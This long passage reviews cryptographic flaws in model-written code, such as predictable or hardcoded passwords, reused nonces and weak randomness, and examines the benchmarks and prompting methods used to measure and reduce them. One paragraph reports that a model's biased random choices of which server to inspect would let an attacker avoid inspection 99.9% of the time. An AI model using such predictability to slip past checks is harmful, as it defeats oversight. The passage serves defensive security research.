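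The behaviour predates these agents. In tests for Trail of Bits' *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024), ChatGPT wrote "random" passwords itself, although it could have run code to generate them. Claude first gave a proper answer but wrote the passwords itself when the question changed slightly. When the tester asked both for a program that creates passwords, they used Python's `random` module. Python normally seeds this module from the operating system, not from the clock as Trail of Bits says, but it is unsafe for passwords either way.

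Running code therefore solves the problem only if the code calls the right generator. When the Gemini models in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* ran their sampling code, the results were the same on every run, probably because the environment fixed the seed. The researchers then told the models to set a new seed each time, for example from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably, and its samples became evenly distributed. A seed taken from the clock is good enough for a simulation, but it is too easy to guess to be used for generating a password.

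A model cannot avoid this bias by working through a random number generator's arithmetic in its own reasoning. The better models reproduced a generator's output more than 90% of the time when they were given its code and a seed. When they had to choose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds, so the bias returned. They could turn a random number into a fair choice only if someone else supplied the number.

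A properly generated password can still leak if the agent prints it into the conversation. According to GitGuardian, the model's provider then receives the password, and it may remain in a log file on the user's computer. In Irregular's tests, Gemini 3 Pro's output included a warning of this kind, but not that the password was predictable. An agent can reduce this exposure by sending the generator's output straight to the file or service that needs it.

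### Invented secrets in configuration files

Configuration files are a natural place for such passwords, because a database or server often won't start without a password. The files that Irregular collected from coding agents included a main password for a MariaDB database and an initial password for a Redis data store, and the Redis password had a comment saying to change it before production. A script for a PostgreSQL database used a password made of recognisable words, which a careful reviewer would probably notice.

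A web service's fallback API key had a prefix followed by 24 hexadecimal characters that alternated perfectly between digits and letters. A random hexadecimal string of that length would do so about once in 18 million attempts. Most reviewers would see only a long, ordinary-looking key.

Models also reuse secrets that don't look random. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) describes 20,656 applications that a researcher generated by prompting various models for production-ready software. Each model had its own stock secrets. `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of the applications, or 5.7%. Invicti attributes this to hardcoded secrets in the training data, which is plausible for such a common phrase. A list of known weak secrets can catch this phrase but may not include a random-looking string that a model invented.

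Model-generated passwords appear in public code. Sky News reports that a GitHub search for a string that typically begins Claude's passwords returned 113 results. Most were harmless, such as documentation, test code and placeholders, but Irregular suspected that some belonged to real servers.

GitGuardian examined 34 million passwords that its monitoring had found on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and compared their character patterns with those in its samples from language models. It classified 28,000 of them, about one in 1,200, as written by a language model. At least 1,800 files of environment settings, which programs read when they start, contained one or more of these secrets, including encryption keys and passwords for outside services.

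The count could be too high or too low. The company set strict thresholds, which probably excluded many real cases, but it gives no false-positive rate. If the method wrongly flagged one in 1,200 human or machine-generated passwords, those errors alone would produce 28,000 matches. Direct evidence of authorship is also scarce. Only 41 of the 8,700 commits with a password attributed to an Anthropic model list Claude as a co-author, although that label is optional.

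GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread. The conclusion deserves some weight because the company sells tools for finding exposed secrets and would benefit from a more alarming one. But the count covers only secrets that people published on GitHub, so it doesn't measure how many model-written passwords protect private systems.

Sky News contacted Google, Anthropic and OpenAI about the findings, and Google and Anthropic declined to comment. None of the password studies covers the models that have since replaced Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The closest evidence is a test in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that includes Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers asked models 1,024 times to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who always targeted the server that Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected least would have avoided inspection 99.9% of the time,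 compared with 75% if the choices had been even.

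## Testing a model for these flaws

Comparing two models, or checking whether a new version is safer than the last, requires a fixed test suite. Its designers have to decide which programs to ask for, how to word the requests, how many answers to collect, how to score them and which rate to report. Each decision can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### The scenario method

Many test suites use small tasks that invite a particular mistake. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* to test a preview version of GitHub Copilot. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could contain a known weakness, requested up to 25 completions for each, and discarded those that would not compile. Using CodeQL and manual checks, they found about 40% of the remaining 1,689 programs vulnerable. OpenAI's earlier test of the model underlying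 Copilot had covered only two cryptographic mistakes, short RSA keys and AES in ECB mode.

The researchers checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was meant to provoke. A program from a SQL injection scenario could therefore count as safe even if it contained a hardcoded key. They also did not check whether the code worked correctly.

In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) repeated the Python part with a newer Copilot. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. Hardcoded credentials fell from 13 of 66 programs to none of 47, but besides changing the model, GitHub had added a filter for such credentials, and the researchers used a different CodeQL query because the original no longer worked.

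Unsafe password storage fell from 40 of 61 programs to 3 of 46. The drop is hard to interpret because the paper describes the flaw as a weak password hash, but the reviewers did not consider how strong each hash was. The replication covered 12 kinds of weakness, which did not include weak randomness or nonce reuse.

### Tasks and wording in CIPHER

*CIPHER*, a benchmark for cryptographic code, has 150 Python tasks covering 58 types of flaw. Each task has three wordings that ask for the same function with the same inputs and outputs. The insecure wording suggests a bad shortcut, such as hardcoding a key for simplicity. The neutral wording asks for production-ready code without security advice. The secure wording requires good practice, such as a unique nonce for each message, and forbids known mistakes.

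Only the wording of the prompt changes, so the researchers can attribute a change in the flaw rate to it. The neutral wording may still lead to fewer flaws than an ordinary request would, because asking for production-ready code reduced demonstration flaws in the tests by Deng and colleagues.

For each task, the researchers also prepared a secure program and a copy with a small edit that introduces one flaw, the target. Any other flaw in a model's answer is incidental. Suppose the target is a fixed IV, and a model generates a random IV but uses encryption that does not detect tampering. Pearce and colleagues would have counted this program as safe because it avoids the target, but *CIPHER* counts it as vulnerable.

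### What CIPHER found

The researchers collected five answers to each prompt from each of seven models, or 2,250 programs per model. The table shows the share of programs in which GPT-4o, used as the judge, found at least one flaw.

| Model | Insecure wording | Neutral wording | Secure wording | All prompts | Flaws per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 1.46 |
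| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 80.7% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 81.7% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 77.1% | 1.10 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 84.5% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% | 0.73 |
| All seven | 76.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 74.3% | 1.08 |

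Newer models have since replaced all seven. The wording made little difference, with only 5.2 points between the pooled flaw rates for insecure and secure requests. Only GPT-5.1, Qwen2.5 Coder and DeepSeek Coder produced the most flaws under the insecure wording and the fewest under the secure one, as expected. GPT-5.1 Codex and Gemini 2.5 Flash had their lowest flaw rates when the prompt encouraged a mistake. Perhaps a request for a shortcut led them to write simpler programs with fewer parts that could go wrong, but the study did not test this.

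*CIPHER* reports that secure prompts often prevented the target flaw while other flaws remained, though it shows the rates for target flaws only in a chart. The small overall change therefore does not mean that the models ignored the secure wording, because fewer target flaws would barely change the overall rate. For example, if half of all programs have the target flaw and 70% independently have some incidental flaw, then 85% have at least one flaw. Halving the number with the target flaw lowers that only to 77.5%.

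The researchers tentatively suggest that models satisfy the specific requirements in a prompt without making the whole program secure. The paper's impact statement overstates its data by giving a range of 56% to 89% "even under explicit secure prompting". That range covers all prompts together, and the range for the secure wording alone was 51.3% to 88.2%.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The paper reports a standard error of about one percentage point for each model's overall rate, but like the Rust study, it treats answers to the same prompt as independent. If all five answers to a prompt always received the same verdict, the standard error for GPT-5.1 would be about 2.2 points.

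### Which rate to report

Benchmarks of ordinary programming ability often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes every test. This measure suits a developer who can run several programs and keep one that works. *CIPHER* instead reports the vulnerability rate, because a developer usually cannot tell which of several working programs is secure, and an attacker needs only one flaw.

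The two rates can give opposite impressions. If 70% of a model's programs are flawed and its answers are independent, the chance of getting at least one clean program in five attempts is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

That would look like a good score, yet a developer who accepts the first answer gets a flawed program 70% of the time.

A vulnerability rate has its own weakness if nobody checks whether the programs work, because a program that does nothing can avoid every mistake. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, ran functional and security tests on the same programs. Suppose b of n programs for a task pass both kinds of test. The chance that a random selection of k programs includes at least one of them is

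func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. If 2 of 100 programs work and are secure, this gives 2% for one attempt and 75% for fifty. The fifty-attempt score is useful to someone with a reliable way to pick out the secure program, and misleading to anyone else. GPT-4o's average over all tasks was 50.2% for one attempt and 70.7% for fifty.

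The share of all programs that work but are insecure can also make a weak model look safer than it is. With one attempt, this share was 30.6% for GPT-4o and 26.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 52.6% of Llama's programs worked, compared with 80.8% of GPT-4o's. Among the working programs, 50% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-4o's were insecure. This last rate is the fairest of the three for comparing models of different ability.

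*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* ran the same tests on 32 models, with 100 answers per task. Of the newest flagship models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest share of single attempts that worked but were insecure (13%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest (28%). The tasks cover software security in general, so these figures don't measure how often models make cryptographic mistakes.

Collecting several answers per task matters most when the aim is to find out which tasks a model fails. If a model makes a certain mistake 20% of the time, a single answer will miss it 80% of the time, five answers 33% and 25 answers 0.4%. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report for the security company IOActive, repeated its tests five times on 20 models. A model's total score typically varied by about 7 points, but 13.8% of the tests went from full marks in one run to zero in another. Testing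 with one answer per task can therefore give a fairly stable average but the wrong result for many individual tasks.

### How far to trust the judge

*CIPHER* takes sensible precautions against erratic scoring. Its judge receives numbered lines of code and the list of flaw types, with instructions to ignore comments and reassuring variable names such as `secure_key`, and to quote the lines that prove each flaw. The judge scores each program several times, and the majority verdict counts.

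However, the judge does not receive the request, so it can only infer what the task required. This matters because the judge must flag missing authentication, which the list defines as leaving out a step that the protocol or the task requires. A helper function that returns unauthenticated data for another function to check would look like a flaw. Authentication failures were the most common kind of flaw across the seven models, so this uncertainty could affect the headline rates considerably.

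Longer programs may also give the judge more to flag. If every cryptographic operation has a 20% chance of a mistake, a program with three operations will contain at least one mistake 49% of the time, and a program with eight will do so 83% of the time, even if the programmer is equally careful in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had exactly twice as many flaws per program as Qwen2.5 Coder 7B. Neither of the paper's two metrics adjusts for length, so the gap could reflect less careful coding, longer programs or both.

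The lack of functional tests adds to this doubt. A model with 7 billion parameters got the best score, and Flood, who describes no functional tests either, ranked the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When Peng and colleagues required programs to work as well as be secure, larger models almost always beat smaller ones from the same family. The small models could plausibly have ranked higher by writing simpler or broken code, but Peng and colleagues used different tasks, so their result doesn't prove this.

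The vulnerability rate also counts every type of flaw equally. A program fails if it has a hardcoded key, and it also fails if its only flaw is keeping a password in memory longer than necessary. The second flaw is hard to avoid in Python because a program cannot reliably erase a string. The judge assigns a severity to each finding, but the headline rate does not use it.

The researchers tested the judge by comparing its verdicts on 210 programs with those of human experts. This sample was 1.3% of the 15,750 judged programs. The researchers report it as 9.33%, which is its share of one model's 2,250 programs.

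The judge's precision was 86.9%, so about one in eight of its reports was wrong. Its recall was 85.3%, so it missed about one flaw in seven. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of flaws, which would be about 2% too low. The judge can still be wrong about any single program, so it is much better suited to estimating an average than to approving code.

The audit figures are also not fully consistent. If they describe yes-or-no verdicts on whole programs, the precision, the recall and the reported accuracy of 85.65% imply that about 52% of the audited programs were flawed, which is below every model's overall rate. The same three figures imply a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, but the paper reports 0.772. The figures may count individual findings instead, but the paper does not specify the unit.

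The researchers say that judge errors mainly affect the absolute rates, not the comparison between models, because one judge scored them all. This is true only if the judge is equally accurate for each model, and they acknowledge that the judge, GPT-4o, may share blind spots with other GPT models. But favouritism is unlikely to fully explain why GPT-5.1 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), which covers other kinds of task, GPT-5 passed 70% of the security tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 50%.

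### Rules, judges and tests that run the code

Rule-based scorers such as CodeQL are inexpensive to run and give the same answer every time. They work well for finding a call to `random.randint` or an outdated hash function, but they can miss many other flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* describes a check of Copilot code by the team behind SecurityEval, an early test suite. CodeQL found the weakness the team was looking for in 18.46% of the samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

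CyberSecEval, a test suite from Meta, uses its own detector, which found 79% of the flaws that people had labelled. Many of the suite's examples are fragments of real projects with missing parts. Peng and colleagues found that the detector still flagged only 562 of the suite's 1,916 vulnerable examples. They also show that a small change in how code is written defeats a rule. For example, CodeQL's check for careless validation of web addresses looks for a few specific string operations, so it misses equally careless code that uses other operations and flags some safe code.

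CWEval runs each program on an input designed to trigger the weakness. It can set a time limit to expose code that an attacker could stall, or use a memory checker to catch a read past the end of an array. Each task comes with one program that passes every test and at least one that works but fails the security test, which confirms that the test can distinguish between them.

Randomness is harder to test this way, because a predictable token works as well as an unpredictable one. The test has to control the source of the numbers. In Python, it could reset the general-purpose generator to the same state before each of two calls:

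```python
random.seed(0)
first = make_token()
random.seed(0)
second = make_token()
assert first != second
```

If `make_token` draws from Python's shared general-purpose generator, the two tokens match and the test fails. If it uses `secrets`, the reset has no effect and the tokens differ. The test would miss a program that creates its own generator or reseeds the shared one from the clock. To catch seeding from the clock, the test would also have to hold the time constant.

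Other flaws have simpler tests. A tester can find a fixed nonce by encrypting the same message twice and comparing the nonces. Restarting the program between the two encryptions can also reveal a counter that begins again at zero. To find a hardcoded key, the tester can install the program twice with separate settings and check whether one copy can decrypt the other's files. These tests need a program that runs, whereas a model judge can score a fragment. Elsayed and colleagues wrote their own analyser to find nonce reuse between two calls in the same program. A test for that mistake must also make the program perform both calls.

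General test suites cover these flaws thinly or don't report them separately. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write complete server applications, then runs them in an isolated environment and attacks them. Exploits succeeded against about half of the applications that passed its functional tests. *SecCodePLT* sorts programs into three groups: not working, working but insecure, and working and secure. The table summarizes coverage according to the published descriptions.

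| Suite | Size | Scorer | Randomness, nonces and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CIPHER* | 150 tasks in three wordings | Model judge | Separate labels for weak randomness, fixed IVs, reused nonces and several key flaws |
| CWEval | 119 tasks in five languages | Functional tests and attack inputs | 31 kinds of weakness, which its paper does not list; signature checking is one |
| *BaxBench* | 28 applications, 392 tasks | Functional tests and exploits | Searches the application's files for passwords and unencrypted secrets |
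| CyberSecEval | 1,916 examples | Rule-based detector | No classification specific to cryptography |
| SecCodePLT | 44 risk categories | Tests that run the code | No separate result known for these flaws |

*BaxBench* could catch a password saved as plain text, but an application that reuses a nonce might pass, because an attack through ordinary web requests may never reveal the encrypted data.

The signature tasks in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* show how much a score can depend on the library. The program has to verify a signed login token, and many of the insecure versions in C, Go and JavaScript used the right key but accepted any HMAC algorithm. Across all 32 models combined, 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the working C programs were insecure, but only 4% of the working Python programs were. The Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it will decode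 a token, so almost every program named one. Someone who tested only Python would mistakenly conclude that models had learned to check signatures properly.

Published tasks also become less useful once they appear in training data, since a model may have seen the answers. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) uses a language model to write new applications, functional tests and exploits, and more than doubles the size of *BaxBench*. It also compares the generated tests with tests written by experts and finds close agreement. Generating new tasks does not by itself broaden the coverage, so someone still has to ask for programs that need random values, nonces and keys.

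### Figures from security companies

The most widely publicised scores come from companies that sell security services. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* covers 11 new models and 80 tasks, with prompts that did not mention security. Veracode reports an average pass rate of 87% for cryptographic algorithms, compared with 83% for SQL injection, 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection, the other three categories.

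The 87% pass rate is encouraging, but the category covers only the choice of algorithm. A program that uses AES with a hardcoded key would presumably pass, because AES is a sound algorithm. A program that reuses a nonce or has a fixed salt would probably pass too. Hardcoded keys and fixed salts were common in GPT-4's Java programs.

Flood reports almost the opposite, with 70.2% of cryptographic programs vulnerable. IOActive tested 27 configurations (models and coding tools) on 730 prompts, 28 of them about cryptography. Rule-based detectors scored all the code. Flood points out that this removes disagreement between reviewers, but a consistent detector can still be wrong.

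The report's most alarming figures come from very few tasks. The 100% failure rates for cryptography in Go, Rust and C# are each based on one prompt given to 27 configurations. C++ and PHP had two prompts each, and Java had three. In C, 21 of 27 programs contained hardcoded secrets, again from one prompt. When every model from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 fails the same task, one prompt is not enough to tell whether the cause is a shared weakness, the wording of the task or an overly strict detector.

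Neither company's numbers are entirely consistent. IOActive's report gives the average security score as 58.9%, 59.8% and 58.1% in different places, and lists TypeScript among the languages with complete cryptographic failure although its table shows 92.6%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the announcement of its report, gives an overall pass rate of 56%, but averages of 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones. No mixture of those groups can average 56%, so the figures must cover different sets of models.

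Both companies have a commercial interest in the problem. Veracode sells tools that scan and repair code, and it recommends several of them by name in the announcement. IOActive, where Flood is a consultant, sells security consulting, and the report recommends expert review of AI-written code. These interests are a reason to check the tasks and detectors before relying on the headline numbers, though they don't make the results wrong.

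IOActive's most useful comparison is between bare models and the tools built on them. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when Flood tested it directly and 78.7% through the Codex application, or 83.8% with an added security skill. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.9% directly and 63.4% through Claude Code. These scores cover all kinds of flaw, and the detectors may respond to how the tools lay out code. Even so, GPT-5.4 gained 19 points through Codex without the security skill, while the best and worst bare models in the same test were less than 9 points apart. Veracode tested only bare models, so its scores may not apply to the coding agents that many developers use.

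## Whether instructions and reference material help

Users of a coding assistant can simply ask for secure code, or they can list specific requirements. Tool makers can also supply documentation, examples or project rules automatically. In most experiments so far, text that identified the particular mistake helped much more than a general request for secure code.

### Encryption questions from Stack Overflow

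An early study, *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, tested GPT-3.5 on 100 questions about encryption in Java, all from posts with at least one security flaw. The researchers then asked for a secure version, and finally asked about each insecure line that remained.

| Request | Answers with no flaw found |
|---|---|
| The original question | 3 of 100 |
| The question plus a request for a "secure" example | 42 of 100 |
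| Follow-up questions about each insecure line | 68 of 100 |

When given only the question, the model repeated nearly every flaw in it, correcting five and adding four. The word "secure" was enough to make the model reject the obsolete DES cipher and ECB mode in almost every case.

Of the 32 answers that never passed, 30 used CBC mode. The researchers counted every use of CBC as a flaw because it doesn't detect tampering, although they consider it safe outside client-server communication. Under a more lenient rule on CBC, only two answers would have failed at the end, and probably more than 42 would have passed at the second stage.

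The rise from 42 to 68 is less useful than it looks, because somebody had to know which lines were wrong. The researchers also told the model to make sure every line was secure and to re-examine its code line by line, but neither request helped. Asking for a production-ready example only added warnings about hardcoded values.

For one question, the researchers wrote a much more detailed prompt that specified a secure algorithm, mode and IV, protection against tampering, and no hardcoded secrets. The generated code used AES-GCM with a random IV, but it also had a fixed salt, a hardcoded password, and a key made with a single SHA-256 hash instead of a key derivation function. The code joined the salt, username and password without separators, so `user1` with the password `password` would get the same key as `user` with the password `1password`.

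When the researchers pointed to the salt, the model correctly explained the danger and replaced it. When they asked whether any other risks remained, it still missed the hardcoded password.

### Java tasks with eleven kinds of prompt

Lu and colleagues made a much larger comparison when they repeated the Java security tasks with GPT-5.5. They used 12 security functions, nine from Java's cryptographic library and three for secure connections, and worded the task for each in three ways. For each wording and each of 11 kinds of prompt, they collected 30 programs from GPT-5.5 and 30 from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, for a total of 23,760 programs.

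A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the intended library. The researchers ran CryptoGuard on the valid programs, and one researcher also read every valid program. The table shows the share of valid programs with a detected misuse.

| What the prompt added to the task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| A general security instruction | 53.3% | 17.7% |
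| Five passages matched by shared words | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Five passages matched by meaning (three versions) | 25.8% to 29.5% | 5.6% to 14.2% |
| Passages that a researcher chose by hand | 21.5% | 9.1% |

The general instruction was to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms and modes, but it didn't mention keys, salts or passwords. It lowered the misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by only 5.2 for Llama. Reference passages matched by meaning lowered the rate by 22.4 to 31.0 points for GPT-5.5 and by 29.0 to 32.7 for Llama.

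The instruction alone gave GPT-5.5 at least three-fifths of the improvement that these passages did, but gave Llama less than a fifth. GPT-5.5 could probably produce most of the secure choices already, whereas Llama needed the passages to show them.

The rates behind these averages varied widely by task. Every valid program Llama wrote for six of the functions, including symmetric encryption and key derivation, had a misuse, but none of its valid programs for public-key encryption or digital signatures did. GPT-5.5's programs had no misuse in public-key encryption, digital signatures or random-number generation, but many of its programs for key derivation, key storage and secure sockets did. The random-number result excludes programs that used a general-purpose generator, because they didn't count as valid.

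### How retrieval works

Adding matched passages to a prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation. Matching by meaning takes four steps:

1. Someone collects reference material and cuts it into passages. Lu and colleagues had 2,954, nearly all from official Java documentation and guides.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages about similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.
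3. The same model turns the task description into a vector q. Software compares q with the vector d of each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when the directions match.
4. The software pastes the closest passages into the prompt, and the code-writing model answers as usual.

BM25, an older method, instead ranks passages by the words they share with the task, giving rare words more weight. A request to turn a password into a key may not contain the word "salt", so BM25 can miss the most useful passage.

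Before the experiment, one researcher marked the relevant passages for each function. BM25 found at least one of them for 18 of the 36 task wordings, while the three embedding models each found at least one for 31 to 33. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better with BM25 than with one of the embedding models. Perhaps almost any text about security leads a strong model to write more careful code, though the difference is too small to show this.

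### Documentation, examples and lists of mistakes

To compare kinds of reference material, the researchers restricted retrieval to one kind at a time, always using the same embedding model.

| Source of the passages | Llama: valid | Llama: misuse | GPT-5.5: valid | GPT-5.5: misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources together | 97.3% | 27.8% | 100.0% | 14.2% |
| Library documentation | 85.3% | 45.7% | 98.2% | 23.1% |
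| Official developer guides | 79.9% | 39.4% | 99.5% | 14.0% |
| Code examples | 97.5% | 21.4% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Descriptions of known misuses | 85.1% | 29.5% | 94.1% | 0.0% |

Both models had their highest misuse rate when given library documentation, and GPT-5.5 did better with the general instruction alone. A plausible reason is that documentation lists the values a function accepts without saying which are safe. The complete examples, which the researchers had screened for misuse, contain safe choices that the model can copy.

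The ranking is uncertain. The 30 programs for each wording are not independent, so Lu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks. Only one of the eight differences from the combined collection was statistically clear, the fall from 14.2% to zero for GPT-5.5. The sources also differ greatly in size. There were only 20 code examples and 13 misuse descriptions, so a search of either for the best five passages had far fewer irrelevant ones to exclude.

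The zero comes from 1,016 valid programs, but the descriptions and the scoring categories both came from the earlier Java study. Each description explained one known mistake, its consequence and how to avoid it. The result shows that GPT-5.5 can avoid mistakes that the prompt describes. It doesn't show whether the model avoids others, such as reusing a nonce in GCM, which neither the descriptions nor the scoring covered.

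This overlap also affects the combined collection. Misuse descriptions made up 0.4% of the collection's passages but 13.9% (25 of 180) of the passages one embedding model selected. That model's selections gave the lowest misuse rates among the automatic methods.

Such a list could still help a team, because the common mistakes are few and well known. But the benefit depends on the model, since Llama misused a function in 29.5% of its valid programs even with the same list.

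The study may not predict how current coding agents behave. The researchers had GPT-5.5 answer without reasoning first, and each program was a single attempt, made without compiler or test results. They also kept the earlier study's low minimum number of key-derivation iterations.

### Project instruction files

Most coding agents read a file of standing instructions, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of each session. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, recommends adding security rules to these files and keeping them concise, specific and actionable. Few projects seem to include such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a paper on security rules for Claude Code, cites a survey of 2,303 instruction files in which 14.8% had security content.

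In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) tested how specific security guidance has to be. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on the same fairly small open model, Qwen3.6, and gave them 27 Python tasks with different guidance in the prompt. The table shows how often the code worked but failed its security tests.

| Guidance | Working but insecure |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
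| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the OWASP principles relevant to the task | 23.3% |
| A relevant principle rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for the exact task | 6.9% |
| A description of the correct fix | 8.1% |

Only the last three rows differ clearly from no guidance. One task involved storing user data in a shared cache, and the relevant OWASP principles included advice to validate data length. The rewritten principle was to limit both the number and size of cache entries. Guidance for the exact task worked best, but its author had to know the flaw in advance.

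Guo and colleagues then built a system that automatically revises the published principles after an agent fails a security test, and keeps a revision only if new runs show an improvement. The agents read the revised principles through their project instruction files. On unfamiliar tasks, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80% to at least 97%.

The evidence on cryptography is thin. Three test tasks concerned broken algorithms, and Codex attempted each task ten times with each set of principles. With the published principles, 17 of the 30 programs worked and none was secure. With the revised ones, 19 worked and all were secure. None of the task categories covered weak randomness, reused nonces or hardcoded keys.

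The gain also disappeared in real projects. On 48 feature requests from existing Python repositories, 13.5% of Codex's working code was secure without guidance and 10.5% to 13.3% with it. About half of the insecure cases the researchers examined required knowledge of the project's own security rules. Codex made a median of 108 tool calls on these tasks, compared with 9 on the small ones. In a third of the examined cases, it never opened the documents containing the principles.

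Agent skills, a related option, are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task requires them. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites research in which skills improved results by amounts that varied with the task, and a survey that found public skills uneven in quality. In IOActive's tests, a security skill raised GPT-5.4's score in Codex by about five points.

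Extra rules can also break working code. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested four agents with and without a 278-word rules file. None of them wrote any of the bugs he checked for in either case, but with the file, Codex's score on hidden functional tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it followed a rule that conflicted with the tasks.

### Security requirements for whole applications

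A paragraph of security requirements may help more when an agent builds an application from scratch. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote 100 specifications for web applications and had Claude Code and Codex build each one twice, once with an added security paragraph. Its requirements included using bcrypt or Argon2 for passwords and reading secrets from environment variables instead of hardcoding them.

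The paragraph reduced the number of scanner findings per application by 35%, with similar results for both agents. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the overall reduction came from findings such as missing security headers and cookie settings, and Andročec gives no separate figure for hardcoded secrets. He also didn't check whether the findings were exploitable.

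The agents installed about twice as many outside packages when they had the paragraph. Among Node.js applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 95% included a login or session package when the agents had the paragraph, compared with 45% when they didn't. The agents apparently treated some requirements as features to build.

Some of the new packages introduced known vulnerabilities. The `bcrypt` package for Node.js, for example, relied on build tools that had published security warnings, while `bcryptjs` and `argon2` did not. All 67 applications that used `bcrypt` or one of two similar packages had at least one serious warning, and the 12 that used only the alternatives had none. Andročec compared these groups after seeing the data, but the result is a good reason to name the package as well as the algorithm.

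The improvement may have come partly from the prompt's added length, since the experiment did not test a neutral paragraph of the same length. Earlier results are mixed. Andročec cites a study of five models in which prompting methods did not significantly reduce the number of vulnerabilities. In *BaxBench*, a general reminder helped reasoning models but not others.

### Existing code as reference material

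An agent also treats the code already in a repository as an example. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, researchers removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents using recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to rewrite it. On average, the rate of secure code was 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when that code was secure.

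Telling agents to follow the existing style strengthened the existing code's effect on new code. Warnings about the existing code and general security hints weakened the effect but did not remove it. These tasks concerned memory errors rather than cryptography. The researchers also had agents build web applications beside existing ones, and the new code was better when the existing applications were secure. A project may therefore benefit from having one well-reviewed encryption function for agents to find.

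### Agents that revise their own code

The most effective prompting method that Tony and colleagues compared was to have the model criticise its code and then improve it. When researchers in the C and C++ study asked newer agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere.

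Specific feedback works even better. Guo and colleagues showed agents the security tests that their code had failed, without naming the weakness, and the agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws without breaking the program. Copilot Chat repaired nearly all the weak random sources when the prompt included the analyser's warning.

The agents did not carry these lessons into new sessions. After fixing a flaw, they wrote the same kind of flaw in 26.7% of later runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen it. None of them saved the lesson in its instruction file unprompted. When asked for a note, the agents usually wrote one, but nearly half of the notes referred to functions or fields specific to that task. The notes clearly reduced repeat mistakes on variants of the same task, but not on different tasks with the same weakness.

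Cryptographic flaws are hard to fix through this kind of revision because ordinary tests usually don't detect them. None of the 2026 experiments described here measured how often agents repair such flaws after a suitable check finds them.

### What a request should specify

Together, these results favour a request that makes the security decisions explicit. For a Java program that encrypts files with a password, it might read:

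```text
Ask the user for the password when the program runs.
Derive the key with PBKDF2, HMAC-SHA-256 and 600,000 repetitions.
Use SecureRandom to create a new 16-byte salt for each file,
and store the salt with the encrypted data.
Encrypt with AES-GCM and a new random nonce for each encryption.
Do not put passwords or keys in the source code.
```

Nobody has tested this wording, and some parts have better support than others. There is direct evidence for saying where the password comes from, because GPT-4 hardcoded passwords far less often when the task mentioned a user. Mentioning the salt and nonce is consistent with GPT-4's good results on tasks that asked for a random IV, and the list of known misuses worked well for GPT-5.5. The number of repetitions comes from OWASP's advice, not from an experiment with coding assistants.

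A request for a random value should state what the value is for. The user could say, for example, that a six-digit code protects an account and must come from `SecureRandom`.

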